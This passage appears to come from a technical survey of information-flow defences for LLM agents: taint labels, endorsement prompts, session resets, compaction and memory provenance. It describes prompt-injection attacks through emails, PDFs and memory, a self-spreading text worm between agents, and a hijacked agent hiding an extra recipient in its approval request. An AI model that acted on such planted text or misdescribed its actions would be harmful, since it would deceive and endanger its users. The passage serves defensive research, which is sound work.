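That agent, Prudentia, extends FIDES and likewise hides untrusted text from its planner. Unlike FIDES, it gives the planner the security rules. The tool descriptions state which calls are consequential and which send data out, and the planner tracks its context's label. Before reading hidden text, the planner is supposed to explain why it needs the text and list the calls it expects to make afterwards. It then either asks the user to endorse the text or reads it and accepts the taint.

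If n calls will need approval after a tainted read, the choice comes down to this:

questions if the user endorses the text = 1

questions if the session accepts taint = n

Accepting taint is better when the agent will take no actions that need approval after reading the text, and endorsement saves questions when it will take two or more. When it will take one, both options require one question, but approving the action is safer because it permits only that action. The planner has to estimate the number of actions before it reads the text, so it can easily guess wrong about something like a to-do list.

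In one run, the user asked for a summary of a day's appointments and for a password-reset link from a recent email. The planner predicted no consequential actions, so it read the text without endorsement and finished without prompting the user. But no label check covered the link, so a link from a forged email could have reached the user in the same way.

### What Prudentia's results measure

The table compares FIDES with Prudentia on AgentDojo, using averages over five runs. Interventions are totals across all completed tasks (the HITL load), and the last two columns give the percentage of tasks completed without an intervention (TCR@0).

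| Model | Completed: FIDES | Completed: Prudentia | Interventions: FIDES | Interventions: Prudentia | Completed with none: FIDES | Completed with none: Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 61.4 | 7.8 | 23.8 | 50.3 | 42.5 |
| o3-mini | 64.3 | 69.8 | 18.8 | 16.4 | 50.1 | 59.1 |
| o4-mini | 75.7 | 73.2 | 36.8 | 19.2 | 53.2 | 59.4 |
| GPT-5 | 78.9 | 80.0 | 41.3 | 7.3 | 57.1 | 72.7 |

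With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many interventions as FIDES (19.2 compared with 36.8) at a similar completion rate. With o3-mini, the number of interventions changed little, but the share of tasks completed without any rose from 50.1% to 59.1%. The gain was largest with GPT-5, which needed about one intervention for every eleven completed tasks. With GPT-4o, Prudentia needed intervention three times as often as FIDES and completed fewer tasks without any, perhaps because the model handled the extra planning badly.

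Endorsement explains only part of the improvement. Asking for an endorsement is an intervention, so endorsement can't have raised the share of tasks completed without any intervention. Kolluri and colleagues attribute much of that increase to the planner making fewer unnecessary reads of hidden text. Choosing between endorsement and approval helped in data-dependent tasks, where Prudentia reduced interventions by a factor of up to 2.5. With GPT-4o, Prudentia cost about twice as much to run as FIDES.

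All these figures count questions and don't measure whether people would answer them correctly. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that the user agrees to every request in a completed run, and that a person would stop any harmful call during an attack. No people took part, so Prudentia would have scored the same even if its real users endorsed every hostile email.

### Releasing a secret once

Prudentia lets users endorse data but requires separate approval for each release of a secret. A user can read a to-do list and see what tasks it contains for the agent, but a user asked to approve the release of a salary file in advance doesn't yet know who will receive it. Sending the file to the payroll office may be fine, but attaching it to a reply to a job applicant would not be.

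*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime of the same name, which is software that runs an agent and carries out its tool calls. When an agent tries to send sensitive data to a destination not already cleared for that data, the runtime can ask a person to approve a single-use release. The release applies to one exact payload and one destination, and it records the versions of the source files, their labels and a deadline.

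The runtime checks these details again just before sending. If the agent has changed the message, or someone has edited a source file, the release no longer applies. If a crash leaves it unclear whether the message was sent, the system counts the release as used and doesn't resend automatically.

In simplified form, data may go to a destination if

(the destination is cleared for the data, or an unused release matches) and the data meets the action's minimum integrity

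A release can satisfy only the part in brackets, so it lifts a secrecy restriction but cannot make untrusted data trusted. It also leaves every label unchanged. In the earlier example of the unanswered emails, Alex could release one exact reply to Marco. The sales figures would stay secret, and the next reply would need its own release. If the email tool accepted only trusted data and the draft was untrusted, even the released reply would still be blocked.

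### Confirming one value for one tool

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proposes an option between approving an action and endorsing a whole email. It protects an agent's long-term memory, which may contain text from strangers. The planner sees only a placeholder for that text until someone confirms an exact value for use with one named tool.

Let DT be the record of everything the system displays for confirmation, together with the decisions. Let Beh be the planner's behaviour, meaning its memory operations, tool calls and replies. For two runs ρ₁ and ρ₂ with the same trusted starting state, user inputs and random choices, Jiang and colleagues prove that

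if DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂), then Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

Untrusted text can therefore influence the planner only through what the system displayed and what the reviewer decided. The theorem doesn't guarantee that those decisions were right. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the reviewer with a program that accepted everything, up to 10% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. None succeeded with an ideal reviewer or with any of the three language-model reviewers they tried, but they did not test attacks designed to fool those reviewers.

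In PerMIT, a user's confirmation of a value is reusable and doesn't depend on the other values in a call. Suppose a user confirms account A and $40 for one payment, then account B and $5,000 for another. The rules would then let the agent pay $5,000 to account A without asking the user. Jiang and colleagues leave attacks that combine confirmed values to future work.

| Permission | What it covers | How long it lasts | Does a label change? |
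|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of a call | one action | one use | no |
| Release in Agent libOS | one payload, one destination | one use, before a deadline | no |
| Confirmation in PerMIT | one exact value with one tool | reusable | yes, for that tool |
| Endorsement in Prudentia | any action based on the text | rest of the session | yes |

### How people respond to approval prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they look at plans more carefully.

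Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the prompt displayed one clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because most testers approved the command even early on.

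The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the results while announcing an automated check to replace most prompts, which gave it a reason to stress how badly people do. The check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Some users avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic found that 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and counts user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions without review, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative.

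Setting rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. Seven of the agent's 18 scripted actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to decide on every action approved these unrequested actions 40.3% of the time. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that the agent asked about.

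The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the rules determined which actions the second group saw. The unrequested actions also weren't attacks, and some were fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. Still, these participants mostly avoided committing themselves in advance, which an endorsement requires.

Better prompts seem to help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge requests such as sending a file to an auditor. The file could look harmless, even though the agent had built it from invoice records the user had said not to share. Each volunteer used one of four prompts.

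| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

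Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising it better is uncertain, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of the requests they saw were unsafe, whereas attacks are rare in ordinary use, so people would probably be less alert there.

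Older research on warnings found similar results. In the studies that Hossain and colleagues review, few people read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed a phone app, and people tended to accept consent dialogs that looked familiar. But how well browser warnings worked depended strongly on their design, so poor results aren't inevitable.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. For example, an agent shouldn't start trusting a sender just because the user has approved ten actions based on that sender's emails.

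All these studies are about permission for actions. Someone asked to endorse an email has to judge what an agent might do after reading it, which may be harder than judging a command. But endorsement prompts would be rarer, so people might take more care over them. Jiang and colleagues did not measure how much effort human review takes, and Kolluri and colleagues left the design of the prompts to future work.

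Products provide no evidence on this either. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 production agents. Fifteen asked for approval while running, but none let users label data as trusted. Wang and colleagues believe such labels fit poorly with how people think about their data.

### Applying the robustness test to a prompt

A person who decides whether to endorse a text is the check in a checked endorsement. Their decision may depend on the text, but everything else that affects it should be trusted. A stranger should therefore not be able to influence when the endorsement request appears, what else it says, or which parts of the text the person can see.

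In Prudentia, fixed code decides when a call needs approval, but the planner chooses which text to submit for endorsement. That is acceptable while the context is trusted. But after one mistaken endorsement, the context keeps its trusted label even though it now contains the attacker's text, which can lead the planner to request more endorsements. Repeated requests can also wear a user down. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), flooding a simulated human approver with requests succeeded 45–60% of the time, even with a limit on how often the agent could ask.

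Kodathala and colleagues also tested who should write the text of an approval prompt. If a compromised agent describes its own action, it can leave out the harmful part, such as an extra recipient. Their system instead uses fixed code to generate the description from the actual call. They tested this with 15 language models as approvers, but not with people. The share of attacks caught rose from 30% to 98%, though the models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks.

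When a user is asked to endorse text, fixed code should likewise display the text and its source. PerMIT's prompt also includes the user's original instruction. If approval unlocks the rest of the session, the prompt should probably also list the kinds of action that will be allowed, since the user can't judge the risk from the text alone.

The user also has to see everything the model will read. Emails and web pages can contain hidden text, including invisible characters. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) recommends that approval screens make such characters visible, convert them to a standard form or reject them. As a simple precaution, the program can endorse only the text it displayed and give the model that version instead of the original.

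Text can also refer to things the user hasn't seen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Likewise, endorsing an installation guide shouldn't cover a script that the agent downloads by following the guide, because the script needs its own label and check.

Long documents are a harder problem, because a user can scroll through forty pages without reading them. If the agent needs only one paragraph, it would help to ask the user to endorse just that paragraph. Another option is to ask the user for a more specific request. The computer-use agent that Seip and colleagues built does this when the task is only "follow the instructions on screen". The user then supplies the missing instructions directly and doesn't have to vouch for instructions that a stranger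 wrote.

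## Can the session return to a clean state?

A program can also remove untrusted text from the model's context, so nobody has to vouch for the text. It can start a fresh session, roll the conversation back to a point before the agent read the text, or have a sub-agent read the text in a separate conversation and then discard that conversation. Any of these can leave the agent with its full privileges, provided that nothing derived from the text re-enters the context without an untrusted label. This condition also applies to the decision to reset, because the text may have prompted it.

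### What a fresh session may keep

A language model has no memory between calls, so apart from chance, its next output depends only on the context it receives. If a program builds a new context entirely from trusted text, the old text can't influence the model through it. The label of the new context is

pc ⊔ label of message 1 ⊔ … ⊔ label of message n

The messages are the ones the program keeps, and pc is the label of everything that influenced whether to reset and what to keep.

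For the agent that sorts bug reports, the new context can include the developer's instructions and the user's original request, but not notes the agent wrote after reading a stranger's report. Strictly, it also can't include a trusted file the agent opened after reading the report, because the report may have influenced which file it opened. In the new session, the agent has to decide afresh whether it needs that file.

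Messages the user sent after the agent read the untrusted content are harder to handle. They count as trusted, but "yes, go ahead" may answer a question that the agent asked because of that content. Without the question, the new session's agent could misread the answer, but including the question brings tainted text back. Tainted text can also return if the user pastes the old agent's summary into the new session, where it is treated as trusted because it came from the user.

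### Fork and clear

Garby and colleagues state the condition exactly in LLMbda, where programs can copy and erase conversations with a model. Each conversation has a label ℓ that covers every message sent in it.

| Command | Effect | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| `send` | adds a message with label n | the conversation's label becomes ℓ ⊔ n; requires pc ⊑ ℓ |
| `recv` | gets the model's reply, which may be code | the reply runs with pc = ℓ |
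| `fork` | runs some code in a copy of the conversation, then discards the copy | the original keeps label ℓ; the result keeps the label it acquired in the copy |
| `clear` | empties the conversation | its label becomes pc; requires pc ⊑ ℓ |

In one example, a program gives the model detailed instructions for extracting postcodes, then processes three addresses in separate forks. Each fork starts with the instructions and adds only one address, so a hostile address could corrupt only its own result.

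LLMbda's `quarantine` function forks the main conversation, clears the fork, and then sends it the untrusted text. A fork starts as a full copy, so without clearing, a hijacked model could put any secrets from the main conversation in its reply. When the fork ends, the main conversation is as trusted as before, but the reply is still untrusted. Sending the reply to the main conversation would taint that conversation unless the program endorsed the reply first.

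### Who decides to reset

The effect of `clear` depends on what caused the program to run it.

| What triggers `clear` | pc | Conversation before | Conversation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A line that always runs | trusted | untrusted | empty, trusted |
| Code the model wrote after reading an email | untrusted | untrusted | empty, untrusted |
| A test of an email's contents | untrusted | trusted | unchanged; the program stops |

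Only a reset that doesn't depend on the email makes the conversation trusted again. If the model decides to clear its own conversation after reading the email, the empty conversation is still untrusted, and so is anything the program adds to it later.

The rule in the last row also prohibits a seemingly sensible precaution, in which a quarantined model checks each email for attacks and the program clears the main conversation whenever it finds one. The main conversation never contained the email, but it might contain the user's instruction to ask before spending more than $500. Anyone who can send a suspicious-looking email could then erase that instruction.

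LLMbda stops the program when a decision based on tainted data would change a clean conversation. Marking the conversation as untrusted after such a reset would not be enough, because if the email passed the check, there would be no reset and the conversation would keep its trusted label, even though the email had determined whether it was reset. The same rule protects secrets by stopping a program that would send the model an extra message only if a secret is true. CaMeL's interpreter lacks this check for variables, so it could reveal whether an account balance was high.

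A tainted session's choice of when to reset can carry more information if it has several checkpoints to choose from. If the session can either continue or return to any of k checkpoints, its choice carries up to log₂(k + 1) bits, or 4 bits for 15 checkpoints. A program can avoid this by resetting the session at points fixed in advance, such as after every email it processes.

Some recovery systems let the model decide when to roll back, because they are designed to fix mistakes rather than to remove taint. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a tool to call when its approach is failing, which returns it to an earlier state "carrying a lesson about what went wrong". *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together, but also keeps information from earlier attempts. If the abandoned attempt included untrusted content, both the lesson and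 the agent's decision to roll back are tainted. The restored session would need an untrusted label, so it would not regain any privileges.

*SafeHarness* (2026) describes a system that rolls back to the latest checkpoint after confirming an attack. It also lowers the agent's privileges by one of four steps, then raises them again after several safe actions in a row, such as five. But if the checkpoint predates the hostile text and nothing derived from the text survives, the session is already clean and its privileges can be restored immediately. If the text is still in the context, five safe actions are weak evidence that the next one will be safe, because the text can still influence it.

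### What a rollback can miss

Removing text from the transcript doesn't always remove its influence on the model. To save time, a server may keep a key/value (KV) cache of intermediate results for text the model has already processed. In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested applications that delete a rejected branch from the transcript but keep using the cache computed from it.

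Their agent had to send a sensitive file to an approved recipient after a branch naming a different recipient had been deleted. They ran nine versions of this test on each of seven open-weight models. In 25 of the 63 cases, the agent sent the file to the wrong recipient, although the transcript no longer mentioned that recipient. Four of the seven models made this mistake at least once. The errors disappeared when the researchers rebuilt the cache from the remaining transcript. They also disappeared when the researchers kept the cache the same length but replaced the wrong recipient's name with neutral text, so the deleted name was the cause.

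The problem arises only when an application reuses a session's cache after a rollback. Caches that match the exact text of each new request aren't affected. Zhang and Yang could not determine whether commercial providers' hidden caches are affected.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) says that a complete rollback must restore the environment, the context, the session history, saved memory and the server's cache. It recommends recording which cache belongs to each checkpoint. The paper's test software made a record whenever data moved between these stores. Each record typically took 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds to make, depending on the type of transfer, and averaged about half a kilobyte.

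Rolling back a session can't undo an action that has already reached another service. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that sends $500 to Bob and then crashes. The framework restores a checkpoint from before the payment, and the agent pays again with a new reference number, so the bank accepts it as a separate payment. A restored session therefore needs a record of what the agent has already done. The program should supply this from its own logs, since the old model's description is tainted. Even an accurate record can carry some of the untrusted content's influence, because that content may have affected which actions the discarded session took.

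*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent runtime that keeps such records in a log that can only grow. A rewind hides later entries from the model and restores files that the agent changed through reversible actions. Auditors can still see the full log. The paper includes a computer-checked proof that hidden entries do not return to the model's view.

### Summaries that lose their labels

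A long session eventually fills the model's context. Many agent programs then use *compaction*, in which a model summarises the conversation and continues from the summary. This does not return the session to a clean state, because the summary derives from everything the model read to write it. Under the join rule, one untrusted web page taints the whole summary.

Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted messages separately, or tracking the source of each claim. A program can also replace old tool results with placeholders. On a software-engineering benchmark they cite, agents using placeholders solved as many tasks as agents using summaries, and cost less to run. But a placeholder doesn't clear taint if the model's later messages stay in the context, because those messages may repeat or reflect what the model read.

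Compaction can be dangerous if it loses track of who said what. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, tested the summarising components of nine coding agents. Five convert the conversation to plain text before summarising it, which leaves no reliable way to tell the user's words from the contents of a file. Planted text appeared in their summaries as an instruction from the user in 87–100% of tests. This never happened with the other four, which record the source of each message in a separate field.

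In a live test, a false approval of this kind led one vulnerable agent to run an attacker's code about half the time. The agent never ran the code in otherwise identical sessions without the planted text. Telling the summarising model to ignore injected instructions stopped only 13–25% of the false attributions, because the program had already lost the information the model needed. Comparing the summary with the user's real messages caught 77% of them and wrongly marked 2% of legitimate content as unattributed.

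Recording sources doesn't clear taint either. Agents that resisted the attack often included the planted text in their summaries and correctly attributed it to a document. The model still reads that text in the summary, so the new context is still untrusted.

Compaction can also lose trusted information. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which summaries kept an average of only 17% of the constraints the user had set. Extracting these constraints separately preserved most of them. If a program extracts them before the agent reads anything untrusted, it can carry them into a clean session.

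### Retries and refusals

An error message can also carry taint from a failed attempt into a new one. When a CaMeL program fails, the planner receives information about the error and writes another program. Garby and colleagues point out that this retry loop runs outside the interpreter that tracks labels. So each attempt starts with clean labels, even though it depends on the earlier error. CaMeL censors its error messages to reduce the risk, but without a formal guarantee.

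Even if it receives no message, the planner can detect whether an attempt failed. If a secret determined whether the policy blocked the program, that outcome reveals one bit of the secret. Many information-flow systems accept a leak of one bit per run, but a retry loop can repeat the leak until it has revealed the whole secret.

Moving the loop inside LLMbda would close this gap, but taint from one failed attempt would then carry over to every later plan. Randori's planner therefore tests programs on an artificial bank account and artificial files first, so it can read every result and error message without becoming tainted. Once a program works, Randori runs it on the real data, and nothing from that run goes back to the planner. Testing this way also prevents a retry from repeating a payment that had already gone through.

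However, Randori cannot repair a program that fails on the real data. Rehearsals can miss such failures, partly because they don't raise information-flow errors, so a program can pass rehearsal and still break a label rule in the live run. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes Baya, a similar system for websites. Baya writes and validates a program without access to live content, and a separate engine then runs it on the real site.

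A refused tool call can also leak information. In *Causality Laundering*, Chinaei describes an agent that asks for a protected file and receives "permission denied" instead of "file not found". The agent now knows that the file exists and could mention this in a later message. Ordinary taint tracking misses the leak because the refused call returned no data to label.

Chinaei's system, ARM (Agentic Reference Monitor), records each refusal and treats the next tool call as possibly influenced by it. In a small test, ARM blocked all three attacks, while a simpler tracker missed them. But the next call may be unrelated to the refusal, and a later call may still use what the agent learned from it.

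If a program discards a tainted session and tells the clean session that a request was refused, that message may reveal something about protected data. It may also let a stranger influence the clean session, because the stranger's text could have prompted the request.

L3M includes an example that limits how much information an untrusted page can pass back. A program starts a sub-agent to read the page, with no network access and no access to the project's files. The program asks the sub-agent one question, accepts only yes, no or unclear, and then ends the sub-agent's conversation. Any other reply, a failure or a timeout counts as unclear. The page can therefore convey at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits per call, as long as the timing carries no further information. The answer can still be wrong, as Eisenach and colleagues note.

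### Sub-agents that keep their tools

A sub-agent can contain taint without giving up its tools. In Language-Based Agent Control, Zhou and colleagues' LIO-based approach, each tool checks the sub-agent's own label. Reading untrusted data lowers the sub-agent's privileges to those of the data's source.

For example, the main agent might ask a sub-agent to read an article and write a message about it to a colleague. After fetching the article, the sub-agent can still use any tools that accept its label, but it can't take actions that require the user's authority. LIO's `toLabeled` seals the finished message, so the main agent can pass it to the messaging tool without becoming tainted. The tool checks the message's recipient and label before sending it.

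Zhou and colleagues also keep the retry loop inside the labelled program. Their system, ELBA, type-checks the model's code before the code can call any tools, and makes the model rewrite code that fails. A tainted sub-agent remains tainted when it rewrites its code. Rewriting took 3.4% of the running time, and 7 of 2,688 runs reached the limit on attempts.

The table shows how many of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks each system completed without attacks.

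| Model | ELBA, policies on | CaMeL, policies on | ELBA, policies off | CaMeL, policies off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 10 | 5 | 18 | 15 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 | 6 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 5 | 16 | 17 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 | 4 | 14 | 13 |

With so few tasks, the difference for any one model is uncertain. But with policies on, ELBA did better with all four models and in larger tests with attacks. It took about three times as long as CaMeL, mainly because it calls a model again when data affects the next step. Its policies still blocked some legitimate actions, as in the attack tests described earlier.

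*AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also gives untrusted tool results to separate workers, and only values that fit a specified format return to the main agent. This isolation alone reduced the attack success rate to 2.19%, and additional checks reduced it to 0.78% on AgentDojo. When there were no attacks, the full system completed 64.4% of tasks, compared with 63.5% for an undefended agent, so isolation did not measurably reduce task completion. However, the returned values still come from untrusted text, so the main agent's context would remain untrusted under the usual label rules.

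Wen and colleagues' tests on an unprotected agent suggest that removing hostile text early is useful even if the label stays. In runs with four tool calls, 60.5% of attacks succeeded when they first appeared in the first result, 15.4% in the second, 5.9% in the third and none in the fourth. They attribute this to the model rereading early text at every later step. Early attacks also have more of the task left to affect, which may explain part of the difference.

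### Lost work and extra tokens

None of these studies measures how much work users lose when they reset a tainted session. In the earlier example of a 20-call session with four untrusted results, rolling back from the end of the session to just before the first untrusted result would discard about four-fifths of the work on average.

Using sub-agents from the start avoids most of this loss and may save tokens. An ordinary agent sends its whole conversation to the model at every step. If a 10,000-token web page enters the context just before the sixth of 20 model calls, the model receives it 15 times, for a total of 150,000 input tokens. A sub-agent that answers in one call receives the page once, along with its instructions. Caching makes repeated text cheaper, so the difference in price is smaller than the difference in tokens. The saving also shrinks if the main agent later needs another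 detail, because a new sub-agent has to read the page again.

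## What taint survives a new session?

Clearing a conversation removes untrusted text from the model's context, but not from anything the tainted session wrote elsewhere. The agent may have saved a note to long-term memory, edited a configuration file or a skill file (stored instructions for a kind of task), written code, scheduled a task or messaged another agent. If these items lose their taint labels when the session ends, the next session treats them as trusted, and a stranger's text gets full privileges without anyone endorsing it.

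### How a saved note becomes trusted

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that starts with a PDF about a new supplier. The attacker has added payment instructions valid only through June 30. The last two columns apply the usual label rules to this example.

| Date | What happens | If labels are stored | If labels are not stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 30 | The agent reviews the PDF at the user's request | session is untrusted | session is untrusted |
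| May 30 | It saves the payment details as a supplier preference, without the end date | note is untrusted | note has no label |
| July 13 | A new session reads the note while processing an invoice | session becomes untrusted | session stays trusted |
| July 13 | The agent requests a payment to the obsolete account | integrity check blocks it | integrity check passes |

The same gap exposes secrets. In an example from Cai and colleagues, a confidential forecast saved in one session ends up in a report three days later because its label disappeared when the first session ended.

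Saving a note also tends to remove signs that its content came from an untrusted source. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a model that condenses its experience into short memories can drop the source and the suspicious wording but keep the part that triggers an action. Digitally signing each memory doesn't solve this, because a signature identifies the writer but not what the writer had read. Ouyang and Hou (2026) point out in *MemLineage* that the agent did write the summary, so its signature is valid.

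### A worm made of text

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, made a self-copying computer worm from ordinary text and tested it on three open-source agent frameworks in isolated systems. A message in a shared channel led one agent to write the attacker's text into a file that it reloads on a schedule. At the next scheduled run, the agent posted the text to a channel, where another agent read it and did the same.

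The worm infected three agents in a row without any human action after the first message, even when the agents ran on different frameworks. It also got an agent with few privileges to pass instructions to one that could run commands. Turning off messaging stopped the spread but not the first agent's infection, while turning off file writing stopped that infection but not the spread.

The two models in the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed the instructions every time. Both are old and small, so newer models may resist more often. But the frameworks would still load the file into the model's context.

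Zha and Wang describe the danger as a sequence:

tainted write to a file → exposed read of that file → high-risk action

An *exposed read* puts the file's contents into a model's context, or into another component that can act on them. An *opaque read* lets ordinary code inspect the file and return only a limited result, such as an error code. After an exposed read of untrusted content, the model's state and everything it writes count as tainted. Only a procedure outside the model, such as a fixed validation check, a signature check or a person's approval, can clear that taint.

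Their defence, RTW-A, breaks the sequence at a different point for each kind of data.

| Data | Restriction |
|---|---|
| Identity and policy files | The agent cannot change them while running |
| Ordinary working files | The agent can write them, but cannot read tainted ones back while it has high-risk privileges |
| Notes for a current task | Write access expires, and the notes cannot set permissions or schedule tool calls |
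| Long-term memory | New entries wait in a separate store until fixed code checks their format, source, scope, authority and lifetime |
| Emails, web pages and messages from other agents | The agent can read them, but then needs approval for high-risk actions or cannot take them |

Zha and Wang prove that tainted text cannot complete the sequence if the runtime controls every exposed read and high-risk action and keeps labels across sessions. The proof assumes that the runtime denies high-risk actions after contamination, but the policy also lets a person approve them, so a mistaken approval could restart the worm. Promoting a memory carries a similar risk, because a false account number can have the right format.

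The researchers installed RTW-A on one of the frameworks, where it blocked every attack they had demonstrated. They say legitimate work continued, but they don't report task completion rates or delays. The rule for working files looks restrictive, because an agent that saves notes from a web page can't reread them and then send an email unless something outside the model clears the notes first.

Messages between agents need labels too. In Agent libOS, the runtime Zhang describes, a message keeps its labels when it passes to another process, so a tainted agent can't remove the taint from its data by sending it through a sub-agent.

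### How often these attacks succeed

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested an email assistant with long-term memory. One hostile email planted an instruction that did nothing until the user mentioned a sensitive subject, such as tax. The assistant then sent the user's message to the attacker. An automated search had tuned the emails to each setup. After 100 ordinary sessions, the attack still succeeded in up to 85% of tests with GPT-5-mini and up to 100% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Four defences reduced success to 0–5% in most setups, but some made the assistant much less useful for certain tasks.

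Models differ greatly in how often they save false memories planted by hostile documents. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested this with memories meant to change an agent's later actions. GPT-5.5 saved them in 91.5% of tests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6.5%. Once such a memory was in the context for a related request, the six models tested acted on it 60–89% of the time. Warnings in a model's instructions helped unevenly. One carefully tuned warning reduced the rate at which Kimi-K2.6 saved false preferences to 6.2%, but attacks adapted to the warning raised it to 64.6%.

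How much taint survives depends on the memory system as well as the model. Chen and colleagues ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. On average, hostile content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases and caused the intended harm in 50.3%. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna one hostile tool result, then a series of ordinary tasks. Across five memory systems, with attacks tuned to each, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in 9–46% of the later tasks.

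### Labels that outlast the session

To stop these attacks, the runtime has to store a label with each item and check it whenever a later session uses the item. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) tested whether showing the labels to the model is enough. Six models each completed five runs of 60 simulated office sessions. Each run included 30 attempts to plant a false detail or instruction through outside documents, for a total of 150 per model. The table gives the percentage of these attempts that later caused a wrong action.

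| Model | No labels | Labels shown to the model | Labels enforced by the runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93 | 67 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A visible label was almost enough for four of the models. But the next version of a model may not respond to labels in the same way, which is a good reason to enforce them in code. The remaining 5% for Llama came from a simulated user who wrongly approved one in ten bad requests. When that user approved half of them, the figure rose to 15%. The planted texts were simple and did not adapt to the defence, so the first two columns probably understate the risk.

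### Recording where each item came from

A label says that an item is untrusted, but not which source made it so. To clean up after an attack, the runtime also needs a record of each item's origins. In MemLineage, every memory lists its parents, which are the earlier items that may have influenced it. Each link has a weight w between 0 and 1. If higher trust numbers mean less trusted, a new memory c gets the label

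trust(c) = the highest trust(p) among parents p with w(p, c) > τ

The operator sets the threshold τ. The simplest version gives every item in the context a weight of 1, which amounts to the join rule. The other versions estimate each item's influence, either by asking a second model or by measuring attention, so that fewer harmless memories inherit taint.

Those estimates can miss taint that passes through several summaries. In one simulation, the weight of the link at step k was 0.9 × 0.7^(k−1), so the first five links had weights of 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With the threshold τ at 0.3, the untrusted label survives four summaries and disappears at the fifth. An entry with no link above the threshold counts as trusted by default, so an attacker gains by making the estimates too low. Ouyang and Hou note that an operator can reverse this default, though this causes more false alarms.

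### Removing what the bad source produced

After someone identifies a hostile source, deleting the original note may not be enough. In Yang and colleagues' tuned attacks, among later sessions that retrieved hostile content, 37–63% retrieved at least one copy that the agent had written after the original attack. Clean-up therefore has to follow the recorded links from the source to every summary, file and scheduled task derived from it.

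Motwani found that when an agent kept no record of where its saved items came from, 67–93% of the planted items it had saved were still in memory after every hostile document was retracted. None remained when the agent kept records. However, the records covered whole sessions, so retracting a document would also remove legitimate facts that the agent saved in the same session. Motwani did not measure that loss.

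Chen and colleagues tested agents that received a general request to clean up their memory. The agents removed or neutralised the hostile content in 86.3% of the poisoned cases, but they also kept all the required legitimate memories in only 56.1%. It therefore seems better to quarantine suspect items first, so that someone can restore the good ones.

Quarantine works only if the memory system enforces it when the agent reads from memory. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five memory systems that held revoked company policies alongside their replacements. Two systems returned both versions and ranked the revoked policy above the current one in every scenario. Agents using those two systems took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The revoked policies came from the company itself, so a check on their origin would have passed them.

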